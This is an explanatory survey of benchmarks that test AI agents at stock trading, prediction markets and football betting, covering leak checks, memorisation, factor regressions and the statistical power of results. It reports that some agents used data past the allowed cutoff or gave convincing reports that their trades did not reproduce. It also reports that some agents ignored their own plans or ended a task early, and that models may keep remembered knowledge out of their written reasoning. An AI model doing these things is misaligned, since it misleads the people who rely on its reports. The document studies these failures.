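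In rta-bench-1, each decision can use only headlines published before that day's close. If a timestamp is unclear, the harness shows the headline later. For example, it treats a headline with a date but no time as published at the end of that day. Orders fill at the next open, at a cost of 5 basis points, plus a tenth of the overnight price change, plus an allowance for the order's size.

The same correction removed most signs that news predicts prices. Wang had GPT-5.6 Luna sort headlines into 11 types, such as earnings, mergers and analyst ratings, and label each as good or bad for the stock. Five of the 22 combinations of type and label had a statistically significant effect on the next day's return when news was matched by date, but none did when Wang used publication times and prices at the next market open. The measured effect of bad earnings news fell from 0.79% to 0.08%.

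A faster agent might do better, but the data are too few to show whether it could profit. For the ten stocks with the most earnings news in 2026, prices moved by 0.40% in the direction of earnings and outlook headlines within about an hour. An agent that traded then and held until the next day's close would have gained 0.41% after costs. Wang treats this gain as not measurable because the estimate is very uncertain, though it is as large as the first hour's move. With all 56 stocks, the gain was 0.24%, also within the range of chance.

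### Hiding names and dates

The models Wang tested may have memorized market events from 2020 and 2022, so Wang replayed these periods both with real names and blind. In a blind run, companies become S01, S02 and so on, dates become day numbers, and every price series starts at 100. The harness also replaces company names in the headlines, hides the names of well-known executives and products, and rescales per-share dollar amounts, so a price target stays the same percentage above or below the share price without revealing the original figure.

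Wang measured what the models remembered by asking them how particular stocks had moved over 20-day windows, without giving them any data. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the guesses put the moves in the right order and 0 if the guesses are unrelated to the moves.

| Model | Period | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2022 | 0.69 | 0.51 to 0.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | After its February 2026 cutoff | 0.25 | −0.05 to 0.55 |
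| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2022 | 0.52 | 0.26 to 0.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2022 | 0.24 | −0.09 to 0.54 |

Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.06 for 2022, so it remembered almost nothing.

Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna the same market data with and without company names. The names could have let the model draw on its memory, but its forecasts were no better with them. In the trading runs, names mostly made agents hold more stock. Across 43 pairs of runs with the same model, period and seed, the named run returned 1.3 points more on average, and it was more sensitive to the market in 38 of the pairs.

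The agents' behavior in 2020 also suggests that they did not use what they knew. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak on February 19, 14% at the low on March 23, and 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. An agent that recognized the period and remembered the recovery would have bought in late March.

This does not make old periods safe for every test. Jia found that a false date alone could change many models' trading ideas, and a stronger model, or the same model with a different prompt, might rely more on its memory. Blind runs also leave clues to the date, such as a headline about lockdowns that could identify 2020.

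### Checking the harness for leaks

Even a careful harness can contain a programming error that shows the agent future prices. To test for this, Wang's program takes a finished run and picks a cut day. It makes a copy of the market in which every price and headline after that day is random, then replays the model's recorded answers on the copy, so the check needs no new calls to the model. Everything the agent sees up to the cut day must match the original run character for character. If anything differs, information from after the cut reached the agent too early.

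Whether the check catches a bug can depend on the cut day. Suppose the agent decides on days 100 and 105, and a bug shows it headlines from the evening of each decision day. A cut at day 102 misses the bug, because the headlines from the evening of day 100 stay unchanged and the check doesn't cover what the agent saw on day 105. A cut at the close of day 100 exposes it, because that evening's headlines become random, which changes what the agent sees on day 100.

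Wang planted four kinds of leak in four recorded runs from each period, making 48 leaks in all. One kind matched news by calendar date, another revealed the next day's returns, a third made headlines appear four hours early, and the last dated some headlines three days early. The check originally cut each period after 30%, 55% and 80% of its days. It caught 36 leaks and missed 12, all in 2026, when no cut fell on a decision day. With the cuts moved to decision days, it caught all 48 and raised no false alarms.

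The check tests only the harness. It cannot detect a model's memory of the period. It also misses wrong timestamps in the original news feed, because it uses those timestamps to decide what came after the cut.

### Separating exposure from choice

An agent with 60% of its money in stocks will make money in a rising market even if it picks them at random. Wang separates this exposure from the agent's choices with a regression on daily returns:

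Agent's return − T-bill return = α + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + error

T-bills are short-term US government debt and stand for a riskless investment. The other terms are the returns of four factors, which are broad investments that anyone could make:

| Factor | Daily return |
|---|---|
| Market | SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, minus T-bills |
| Size | Small companies minus SPY |
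| Growth | The Nasdaq 100 index minus SPY |
| Momentum | The best third of the stock list minus the worst third, ranked by returns from six months to one month earlier |

The regression finds the values of b, the agent's exposures, that best fit its daily returns. Alpha (α) is the average return that the exposures don't explain. Suppose the market earns 12% more than T-bills in a year, growth stocks trail SPY by 3%, and the other two factors earn nothing. An agent with a market exposure of 0.6 and a growth exposure of −0.2 should earn 0.6 × 12% + (−0.2) × (−3%) = 7.8% more than T-bills. If it earns 8.5% more, its alpha is 0.7%.

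Wang analyzed 91 runs, 48 of them blind. The table gives average returns for the blind runs and for two simple strategies that used the same 56 stocks.

| Trader | Blind runs per period | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 7.8% | −3.7% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 | 6.3% | −8.4% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 7.2% | −5.3% | 16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 8.1% | 0.4% | 25.4% |
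| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | −0.6% | −1.6% | 10.6% |
| Trend-following rule | – | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |
| Equal amounts of all 56 stocks | – | 11.4% | −12.4% | 40.1% |
| SPY | – | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |

Every model lost less than SPY in 2022, but this isn't clear evidence of skill, because the agents had only 44% of their money in stocks that year and a half-invested account loses about half as much as a fully invested one. The trend-following rule, which makes no forecasts, earned more than any agent in 2020 and 2026, but five of the six models beat it in 2022.

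None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. This is weak evidence about any single run, because the standard error of an alpha estimated from a year of daily returns is typically 7.2 percentage points a year, so only an alpha of about 14% or more would have been significant. The average alpha across all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. The agents are therefore unlikely to have much general skill at picking stocks.

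In the median run, exposures accounted for 78% of the return, with each part of the return counted at its absolute value. For example, if exposures add 7 points and alpha subtracts 2, the exposures' share is 7 / (7 + 2) = 78%.

The regression assumes that an agent's exposures stay the same all year, but in 2020 they clearly changed. When an agent sells near the bottom and misses the rebound, some of that loss can end up in alpha, so a negative alpha may reflect bad timing as well as bad stock picks.

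Returns also varied widely between runs of the same model. The six blind runs of GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026 returned between 1.5% and 16.1%, and only one beat SPY. The highest and lowest returns came from the same seed. In rta-bench-1, the seed fixes only the order of the company aliases, and the model still samples its answers. Repeated runs with the same seed ended 5.4 percentage points apart on average, about as far as runs with different seeds (5.2 points). Small changes Wang made to the code between the repeated runs may explain part of their difference.

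Instructions changed how much the agent invested much more reliably than which stocks it picked. In a smaller test with GPT-5.6 Luna on nine stocks and index funds, Wang told the agent to keep 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or weak. Its share in stocks fell by 30.3 percentage points on average and its maximum drawdown by 9.4 percentage points, with no measurable effect on its return. None of the other rules Wang tried improved its choice of stocks.

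### Trades against random trades

A run has one final return but may contain more than a hundred trades, which can also be tested for skill. Wang scored each purchase by how much the stock beat SPY over the next five days, and each sale by how much the stock trailed SPY. The program then replaced each stock with a random one from the same sector on the same day and repeated this 1,000 times. If the agent bought Nvidia on a Tuesday, for instance, the random versions bought other technology stocks that Tuesday. Comparing the real trades with the random ones shows whether the agent's choice of stock added anything to its choice of sector and day.

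If an agent has no skill, its average trade should rank, on average, at the 50th percentile of its random versions. The 91 runs averaged the 54th percentile. Seven ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, both slightly more than chance would give. A similar test on whole portfolios gave the 48th percentile.

After 20 trading days, the stocks the agents had bought were 1.01% ahead of SPY, and the stocks they had sold were 0.94% ahead. An agent's purchases could therefore look good on their own, even though the stocks it sold did almost as well. Both groups beat SPY because Wang's list contains 56 of today's largest US companies, many of which became so large because their shares rose after 2020.

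### What the headlines were worth

The five models that traded regularly (all except Llama 3.2 3B) were each more likely to buy stocks with positive news. But the news score in the prompt had almost no relation to returns over the next five days, with a rank correlation of 0.004.

Wang then changed only the news. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash each traded all three periods blind, with three seeds per period, which gave 18 pairs of runs for each change.

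| Change | Difference in return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No headlines | −0.3 points | −3.4 to 2.7 |
| Another company's headlines | −2.2 points | −5.3 to 1.1 |
| News matched by calendar date | −1.4 points | −4.4 to 1.9 |

None of the changes had a measurable effect, although the intervals are wide enough that a moderate effect is possible. Headlines may have been useful as a warning, since removing them made the agents' worst five-day loss 0.8 points larger, with an interval from 0.2 to 1.5. But replacing them with another company's headlines caused no measurable increase in that loss, so the agents probably were not benefiting from the content of the news about their stocks.

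The last row shows that publication times and next-open fills protect against different errors. These agents could read the evening's headlines before deciding, but this produced no profit because they had to buy at the next open, when the price already reflected the news.

In StockBench, Kimi K2's return was 1.9% with news and 1.4% without it, while GPT-OSS-120B's was −1.2% in both cases. Chen and colleagues conclude that news matters, but Kimi K2's returns usually differ by more than half a percentage point from one run to another.

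Wang's results cover models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to mid-size commercial ones, not the largest available. The agents decided once a week, in a single reply, without tools or long-term memory. A larger model that could search for company documents and trade within minutes might do better. So might one that traded small companies, whose prices react to news more slowly. The companies were chosen with hindsight, which raises the returns of anyone who trades from the list, so comparisons with SPY make the agents look better than they are, especially in 2020.

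### Masked Chinese stocks

In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hid names and dates in a different market, with larger models. They introduced KTD-Fin, which replays the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies. The agents see only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them.

Step-3.5-Flash justified one purchase by calling the company a liquor leader, which it could not have learned from prices, but it cited only price movements when names were hidden. Its returns hardly changed. In tests of about 43 trading days between April 2024 and April 2026, its median return was −2.11% with names and dates and −1.83% without them. To test the masking, Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify 200 masked stocks and dates. The best model included the right company among five guesses 10.2% of the time, and no model got both the company and the approximate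 date right more than 1.5% of the time.

The main test ran ten models on masked data from January 1, 2024 to April 10, 2026. Zhu and colleagues split each day's return by the agent's actual holdings instead of assuming fixed exposures. For each stock, they estimate the return expected from the market that day and from the stock's style, such as recent momentum or volatility. What remains is specific to the stock:

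Selection alpha for the day = sum over all stocks of (share of account in the stock × stock's unexplained return)

If a stock makes up 10% of the account and rises 2.5% when the expected rise, given its market and style, was 1.5%, it adds 0.1 percentage points to the account's alpha. Under this measure, selling before a general fall changes the market part of the return, not the alpha.

| Model | Market | Style | Selection alpha | Leaderboard return |
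|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 41.8% | 29.2% | −0.7% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 11.8% | −14.9% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.0% | 16.6% | 0.2% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.3% | 23.6% | −38.5% | 8.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 32.1% | 22.0% | −77.8% | −24.2% |

The other five models, Doubao-Seed-2.0, MiniMax-M2.7, Step-3.5-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1, all had negative selection alpha. The parts don't add up to the leaderboard return because they are sums of daily returns averaged over runs, while the leaderboard shows the median run's compounded return.

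Half of the models beat the index, which gained 36.9%, but all except Claude Opus 4.7 had a negative selection alpha, and its alpha of 0.2% is practically zero. GPT-5.5 ranked second by return but sixth by alpha. The four models with the worst alphas also traded by far the most, which may have contributed to their poor results. Their annual turnover was 73 to 101 times the account's value, compared with 14 to 44 times for the others.

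### OpenPM

The timing rules in rta-bench-1 mainly concern news. *OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) records when every piece of information became available, including company filings, economic figures and trading data. A quarterly report is treated as available from the moment the US regulator accepted it, not from the end of the quarter. Agents manage $1 million in S&P 500 stocks, buying at the ask and selling at the bid.

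Cai and colleagues replayed 44 trading days, from March 2 to May 1, 2026. In the main experiment, one model acted as a group of analysts and scored up to 50 stocks, and another chose the portfolio. The researchers saved the analysts' scores so that five models could build portfolios from the same evidence: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2. The baseline split the money equally among the 20 or so highest-scoring stocks.

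The baseline earned 7.2% with scores from GPT-5, and four of the five models beat it by 1.1 to 5.3 percentage points. When the scores came from DeepSeek-V3.2, the baseline earned 8.0% and none of the models beat it. Cai and colleagues conclude that good analysis matters more than which model builds the portfolio. But each portfolio was built on a single day and stayed unchanged for two months, so a few stocks could have decided the result.

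The models ranked differently when they traded daily. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 13.7% and DeepSeek-V3.2 earned 9.7%, both ahead of SPY's 5.8%. GPT-5, which was the best model in the first experiment with either set of scores, came last with 4.2%. Qwen3-Max made 7.4% before costs but only 4.8% after them, because it traded so much. Each result comes from a single run, with no factor regression, and Cai and colleagues do not claim that the results show alpha.

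### Agents that build their own backtests

In all these benchmarks, the harness keeps future data away from the agent. In *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the agent is responsible for avoiding it. A language model plays an investor who has a particular strategy in mind but reveals its details only when the agent asks. The agent must find its own data on the web, write a backtest and deliver the results. The investor sets a cutoff date for the data, but nothing prevents the agent from downloading later figures.

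Programs then check the delivered files to confirm that no row of data is later than the cutoff, that every trade came after the signal that caused it, and that the agent used no company figures before the day they were announced. The programs also try to recalculate the reported returns from the list of trades.

Cao and colleagues tested four coding agents: Codex running GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5, Kimi Code running Kimi K3, and Gemini CLI running Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each attempted ten tasks three times. Of the 120 sessions, 55 kept their data within the cutoff and 63 had no look-ahead in their trades. A session that delivered nothing to check also failed, so a failure does not necessarily mean the agent used future data. Codex kept its data within the cutoff most often, in 24 of its 30 sessions, while the other three each did so in 9 to 11.

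No session passed every check, and none delivered trades that reproduced its reported returns. The five-minute limit on each turn probably contributed, since 70% of the agents' turns reached it. But the simulated investor was satisfied in 35 sessions, and 15 of these used data from after the cutoff or filled trades before the signals that were meant to trigger them. A convincing report is therefore poor evidence that an agent's backtest used only past data.

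The agents can learn from repeated attempts. Cao and colleagues gave Claude Code a lasting memory and feedback after each attempt, and it passed all ten tasks after a median of 34.5 sessions per task.

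## Replaying prediction markets and a betting season

PredictionMarketBench and KellyBench replay markets in which every bet eventually settles. PredictionMarketBench, a simulator by Arora and Malpani, replays a few days of Kalshi trading in fine detail. KellyBench, by Grady and colleagues, replays the betting odds for a whole season of English football, and the agent must build its own forecasting model.

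### How PredictionMarketBench replays an event

Each episode covers one real-world event and consists of four files. The first lists the contracts, the start and end of the recording, the agent's starting money and the fee rules. The second contains timestamped order-book snapshots, the third contains timestamped trades, and the fourth contains the outcomes. The agent can access the market only through a fixed set of functions, such as checking prices or placing an order, so it cannot open the outcomes file.

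The simulator processes the snapshots and trades in chronological order, using sequence numbers to break ties. At fixed intervals it pauses and calls the agent. The prompt gives the agent's cash, its holdings, the best prices (such as a bid of 46 cents and an ask of 49) and the time left until settlement. The agent then has up to three rounds of tool calls, for example to view the full order book and place an order.

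If the agent buys 10 contracts immediately, the simulator fills the order from the offers at 49 cents and charges the taker fee. If the agent instead bids 46 cents, its order joins the queue. The simulator then replays every recorded event up to 12:05. If people sell enough contracts at 46 cents to clear the queue, the agent gets its 10 contracts for $4.60 plus a maker fee of about 4 cents. At settlement, the contracts pay $10 or nothing.

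The agent cannot cancel its bid before 12:05, even if news at 12:01 makes the contract nearly worthless. More frequent calls would reduce this problem but cost more. The shortest episodes last 37.4 hours and need about 450 calls at five-minute intervals, or about 27,000 at five-second intervals.

The model has no memory between calls, so it receives information about its current holdings but not its reasons for buying them. It also received no news in these runs. Arora and Malpani suggest that agents could consult outside data, such as a historical weather service. A tester who adds such a service would need to check that it returns only forecasts issued at the time, because a weather archive may also contain temperatures measured later.

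### Three traders on four events

The four recordings from January 2026 contain about 379,000 order-book snapshots and 297,000 trades. One of the two football episodes covers college football, and the other covers a National Football League (NFL) game between Buffalo and Jacksonville. Three traders each started every episode with $1,000.

One was GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from 2025. It was instructed to be conservative, to trade only with a clear advantage and to prefer maker orders because of their lower fees. Another traded at random, with a one-in-ten chance at each step of placing an order for one to three contracts and a limit of 10 contracts in any market.

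The remaining trader used Bollinger Bands, a simple rule for betting that a price will return toward its recent average after an unusually large move. The trader bought when the price fell to around two standard deviations below its average and sold when it rose to around two above, with both measures calculated from the last 20 prices. If the average was 50 cents and the standard deviation was 2 cents, it would buy at around 46 cents and sell at around 54.

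| Episode | Contracts available | GPT-4.1 nano | Random trader | Price rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin price | 23 | −$64.79 | −$2.89 | +$64.10 |
| New York temperature | 6 | +$7.49 | −$0.75 | +$0.87 |
| College football | 2 | −$34.07 | +$0.62 | $0.00 |
| NFL game | 2 | −$19.25 | −$2.11 | +$1.71 |
| Total | 33 | −$110.62 | −$5.13 | +$66.68 |
| Contracts traded | – | 2,077 | 83 | 714 |

The random trader lost little because it hardly traded. It lost 6.2 cents per contract, slightly more than the 5.3 cents that GPT-4.1 nano lost. If it had traded as much as the model at the same loss per contract, it would have lost about $128, so the totals don't show that the model chose its trades worse than chance. The per-contract losses are poor evidence that the model chose better, because they count a contract bought at 5 cents the same as one bought at 90.

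Despite its instructions, GPT-4.1 nano placed 603 orders in about 2,150 calls. Its account fell 36% from its peak during the Bitcoin episode but finished that episode only 6.5% down.

The price rule earned 96% of its profit on Bitcoin. All 23 contracts in that episode depended on Bitcoin's price over a day and a half, so they amount to little more than a single result. The rule also relied mainly on maker orders, so its profit depends on the simulator's assumptions about the queue.

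Four episodes are too few even to show that GPT-4.1 nano loses money in general. Its average return was −2.8%, about 1.8 standard errors below zero. With four results, it would have to be about 3.2 standard errors below zero to be statistically significant. The price rule's average return was only about one standard error above zero.

The test cannot rank language models either, since it includes only one. A larger model with a memory and access to news might do much better. A model trained after January 2026 might also do better, but only because its training data included the football results.

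Arora and Malpani acknowledge that the sample is small and warn against repeatedly adjusting a strategy on the same four episodes. A tester who tries enough versions of the price rule will eventually find one that profits on all of them, whether or not it would work on a fifth.

### Which parts of a replay repeat exactly

Arora and Malpani designed their simulator to repeat a run exactly. The random trader makes the same trades each time because its seed comes from the episode's name, and the price rule does too because it involves no randomness. A language model running on its developer's servers may not make the same trades when a run is repeated.

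GPT-4.1 nano ran at a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token (a word or part of a word). At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, but the probabilities can differ slightly between identical calls. A server usually processes requests from many users together, and the number of requests can change the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can produce a slightly different sum. This usually doesn't affect the model's choice, but it can when two tokens are almost equally probable.

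One changed answer can affect the rest of the run. If the model buys at noon in one run and waits in another, the two prompts at 12:05 will show different cash and holdings, and the accounts may differ more as the runs continue.

| Part of the test | Does it repeat exactly? |
|---|---|
| Recorded prices, trades and outcomes | Yes |
| Fills, fees and payouts for the same orders | Yes, with the same simulator settings |
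| Random trader and price rule | Yes, with the same seed |
| A language model's saved orders, replayed | Yes |
| New answers from a hosted model | Not necessarily |
| New requests to an outside data service | Not necessarily |

The harness saves every prompt, tool call and tool result, so another tester can check how the simulator calculated the $110.62 loss without calling GPT-4.1 nano again. Finding out whether the model would lose a similar amount next time requires new calls, preferably many.

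Repeating the replay exactly also can't show whether a profit was due to luck. Running the price rule on these files a hundred times would produce the same $66.68 profit each time, along with any errors in how the simulator fills orders. Testing whether the rule works requires more events.

### A season of betting

KellyBench, published in April 2026, replays the 2023–24 English Premier League season, which has 120 matchdays (dates with at least one match). The agent starts with £220, but Grady and colleagues scale their results to a £100,000 starting balance.

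The agent receives match results from 1993 onward, bookmakers' odds from 2002, and player statistics from 2008. It can write and run programs on a computer without internet access. Most agents train a statistical model to predict matches.

On each matchday, the agent sees the fixtures and the bookmakers' odds from shortly before kickoff. It can bet on a home win, a draw or an away win, and on whether the match has more or fewer than 2.5 goals. The harness then settles the bets and provides the new results and player statistics, so the agent can retrain its model before the next matchday. A season takes 500 to 1,000 tool calls, and one run of a model like GPT-5.4 costs about $2,000.

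The agent must place at least one bet every matchday, so it cannot avoid the work by never betting. But the bet can be as small as a penny, which lets an agent that sees no good bets preserve its money.

The odds give the total payout per pound staked. In the opening match, Burnley against Manchester City, they were 8.0 for a Burnley win, 5.5 for a draw and 1.33 for a City win. Dividing 1 by each gives implied probabilities of 12.5%, 18.2% and 75.2%. These add up to 105.9%, and the 5.9% above 100% is the bookmaker's margin. The margin averaged about 5.3% over the season, so a bettor whose forecasts are no better than the bookmaker's can expect to lose about 5 pence per pound staked.

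After each matchday, the agent's reward is the change in the logarithm of its account:

Reward = ln(account after settlement / account before the bets)

The rewards for a season add up to the logarithm of the final account divided by the starting one. An agent that loses half its money and then gains 50% gets rewards of −0.69 and +0.41, a total of −0.29, because it has 75% of its original money left. The reward for losing everything is minus infinity. The Kelly stake, which gives the benchmark its name, maximizes the expected reward.

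In one run of Claude Opus 4.6, a bad forecast led to a bad bet. Its statistical model gave newly promoted Burnley a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, the reigning champions. At odds of 8.0, the full Kelly stake would have been 31.5% of the account. Claude's program staked a quarter of that, £17, on Burnley, plus £6 on a draw and £5 on fewer than 2.5 goals. City won 3–0, and the account fell from £220 to £192, for a reward of −0.14. Claude later rebuilt the model to blend in the bookmaker's probabilities, and the account recovered from a low of £135 to finish at £219.

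### What the models lost

Every model lost money on average over five runs, and only three of the 25 runs made a profit. The last column shows how much worse each model's log loss was than the market's on the bets the model placed. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecast of 70% scores 0.36 if it comes true, and a forecast of 40% scores 0.92.

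| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Ruined runs | Average bets | Log loss above the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 | 115 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 | 202 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 | 221 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 | 360 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 | 178 | 0.080 |

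GPT-5.4's average of 115 bets is below the 120 that the rules require, so the counts probably leave out some penny bets.

The market's probabilities were better than every model's. The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because it covers only the bets they placed, where they disagreed most with the market, but those are also the forecasts that lost them money.

GPT-5.4's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 was not statistically significant and depended heavily on one match. In its best run, GPT-5.4 bet £8.64 at odds of 10.0 on the match between Arsenal and Aston Villa, and the bet paid £86.40. That run staked 8% of the account at a time, which implies that the account had fallen to about £108 from a peak of £496. If the bet had lost and later stakes had shrunk in proportion, the run would have ended about 28% down instead of 34% up. GPT-5.4's average return would have been about −20%, well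 behind Claude's.

The lead that GPT-5.4 and Claude had over Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 is more reliable, but Grady and colleagues caution that their significance tests may overstate the differences because all the runs bet on the same 380 matches.

Grady and colleagues have revised the results once. The first release tested eight models, according to Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026). They then raised the number of runs per model from three to five and dropped Grok 4.20, Arcee Trinity and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Two of Trinity's three runs placed no bets because the model failed to use the betting tools. Two of Grok's three runs declared the season over before it ended, and the third went bankrupt. The revised averages therefore describe only models that could operate the harness reasonably well.

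### Plans that the agents did not carry out

Many losses had little to do with forecasting football. In seven of the 25 runs, the agent wrote a program to calculate Kelly stakes but never used it when betting. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct one, then repeatedly sent garbled commands instead of running it. One such command eventually bet £251, or 98% of its account, on Burnley against Luton. The account had been about 16% above its starting value.

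Newly promoted teams caused problems in 22 runs. Luton had not played in the top division since 1992, so the agents had no Premier League results for the club. In one run, GLM-5 identified this gap on the first matchday and stopped betting on Luton's matches. It kept betting on Burnley and Sheffield United, the other two promoted teams, although its data on them was also a poor guide. In another run, GLM-5 wrote three reports that correctly attributed its losses to overrating home teams and assuming that 25% of matches would be draws, but it did not correct either mistake.

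Agents also misjudged their own backtests. Claude's most profitable run began with a backtest that showed a 9,858% return because the agent had tested its statistical model on data used to train that model. The run still earned 21.5% over the season. Grady and colleagues attribute the profit to cautious stakes, which were a quarter of the Kelly amount and never more than 8% of the account.

Runs that kept retraining and adjusting their strategy lost 11.1% on average, while those that never changed lost 70.0%. Adapting probably helped, but most of the fully adaptive runs came from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were also better at other parts of the task. The only Gemini 3.1 Pro run that retrained gained 33.7%, while the other four lost 91% on average. This comparison holds the model fixed, but luck could still explain much of the gap because only one run retrained.

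### Is the market simply too hard to beat?

Because of the bookmaker's margin, anyone who bets regularly normally loses money. Suppose an agent with no advantage over the market stakes 5% of its account on each bet. Its expected loss is 5% of each stake, or 0.25% of its account per bet. After 115 bets, the expected loss is 25% of the account, and after 360 bets it is 59%. These figures are only illustrative, since actual stakes varied, but they show that Gemini 3.1 Pro could have lost most of its money just by betting so often.

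Grady and colleagues acknowledge that Premier League odds are among the hardest to beat. Odds from just before kickoff may reflect team lineups and late injuries that the agents could not see.

But an agent does not have to beat the market to avoid large losses. One that bets a penny on each of the 120 matchdays can lose at most £1.20, or 0.5% of its account. Every model lost more than that on average. In one run, GPT-5.4 came close to this strategy. It used about 160 tool calls to build a statistical model, found that the model's log loss was 0.974, slightly worse than the market's 0.971, and bet pennies on 60% of the matchdays.

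Grady and colleagues respond to the objection that the market is too hard with a rubric that scores how sophisticated a strategy is, regardless of whether it made money. They developed it with people who had worked at quantitative betting funds, and its 45 criteria are worth a total of 52 points. For example, a strategy gets no points if it ignores the Kelly stake, one if it uses the full stake, and two if it uses a fraction of it. It gets another point for treating promoted teams separately, and one for allowing for the fact that some patterns will look profitable by chance when many are tested.

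Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, at 26.5%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 22.3%, GLM-5 at 17.3%, Kimi K2.5 at 12.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 8.8%. Runs that scored 11 to 18 points on the rubric went bankrupt about 8% of the time, compared with about 55% for runs that scored at most 5. This link is partly built in, because the rubric gives points for careful staking, which directly reduces the risk of bankruptcy.

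Two more tests checked whether the setup was limiting Claude's performance. In one, Claude received a research report and more than 30 papers on sports forecasting and betting. It used one well-known method from the papers more often, but its rubric score, averaged over the three runs in this comparison, stayed at 29.5%. The other test also replaced the harness with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. Average returns fell in both tests, but each used only three runs. Claude's returns in the main test had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points, so even a sizable benefit could have gone unnoticed with so few runs.

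When Claude received the rubric, its score rose to 55.0% and its average loss over three runs was 0.7%. This suggests that some of the earlier losses were avoidable, although with so few runs the improvement in returns could be due to chance. The rubric also makes the task easier because it specifies which methods to use.

Human results give some support to the claim that the market is beatable. A person with two years of experience in building football models spent a week on the task, scored 73.1% on the rubric and earned 5.1%. An AI researcher who was new to betting lost 4.3%. The Dixon-Coles model, a standard statistical method from the 1990s, lost 15.4%. It did better than three of the five language models but worse than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

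The experienced bettor's profit is weak evidence, though, because it came from 39 bets and the bettor's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money. The rubric shows that the agents neglected methods professionals consider important, but it doesn't show that those methods would have been profitable at these odds.

### What the models may have remembered

The season ended before the knowledge cutoffs of all the models tested, so their training data probably included the results. Grady and colleagues told the agents to follow fixed rules instead of intuition. An agent that disobeyed would be banned from betting and lose its account.

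GPT-5.4 did remember at least one result. Its reasoning included Burnley's 0–3 loss to Manchester City, but it then decided to rely on its statistical model anyway. Grady and colleagues believe the agents generally obeyed the instruction. An agent that used remembered scores would need to keep changing its rules to fit the coming matches, and the researchers saw no sign of this.

The losses are stronger evidence, because reliably remembering even a small share of the results would have been very profitable. An agent that remembered 38 of the 380 results and staked 10% of its account on each at odds of 2.0 would have multiplied its money by 37, and none of the runs came close to that.

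Memory could still have had a smaller effect. The season averaged 3.28 goals per match, compared with a historical average of 2.67, and had 82 draws instead of the usual 97 or so. Statistical models of football often raise the probability of a draw to match past seasons. An agent that remembered the season as high-scoring could leave out this adjustment without saying why and bet against draws. Grady and colleagues raise this possibility but doubt that current models can hide such reasoning. In the experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, however, models kept knowledge of later events out of their written reasoning while their forecasts still appeared to benefit from it, which gives some reason for caution.

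If memory helped the models, they would have lost even more without it, so the finding that they lose money still holds. A future model that made a profit on the same season would be much harder to judge. Grady and colleagues therefore plan to add a live version once models start to do well.

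## How much a trading result can prove

An agent's return reflects its skill, its exposures and its luck. In a test that lasts only weeks, luck can easily matter most.

### How long a stock test must last

In the median run of rta-bench-1, one year of daily returns left the agent's yearly alpha with a standard error of 7.2 percentage points, as Wang reports. If luck on one day is unrelated to luck on the next, and the agent keeps trading in the same way, the error falls with the square root of the number of years, T:

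Standard error of yearly alpha = 7.2 / √T

Researchers usually call an alpha statistically significant when it is at least about two standard errors from zero. If the standard error is 7.2 points after one year, a true alpha of 5 points a year is two standard errors from zero after (2 × 7.2 / 5)² ≈ 8 years. An agent with that alpha would then have only a 50% chance of a significant result, because its measured alpha is as likely to be below 5 points as above. For an 80% chance, the test would have to last about 16 years.

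Live tests are much shorter. Over 50 trading days, about a fifth of a year, the total alpha has a standard error of 7.2 × √(50/252) ≈ 3.2 points, while the agent's true advantage adds only 1 point.

Choosing a winner from many agents adds to the problem. Suppose 20 agents with no skill trade independently for 50 days. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best agent would show an alpha of about 6 points (1.87 × 3.2) by luck. LiveTradeBench ran 21 models for 50 trading days, and its best stock return was only 2.7 points above the median. Rankings based on luck don't last, and in Prediction Arena the rankings almost reversed between the run's two phases.

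### How many contracts a test needs

A contract bought at 50 cents gains or loses 50 cents, so its result has a standard deviation of 50 cents. For an agent with a true edge of 3 cents per contract, the number of independent outcomes needed to reach two standard errors is:

n = (2 × 50 / 3)² ≈ 1,100

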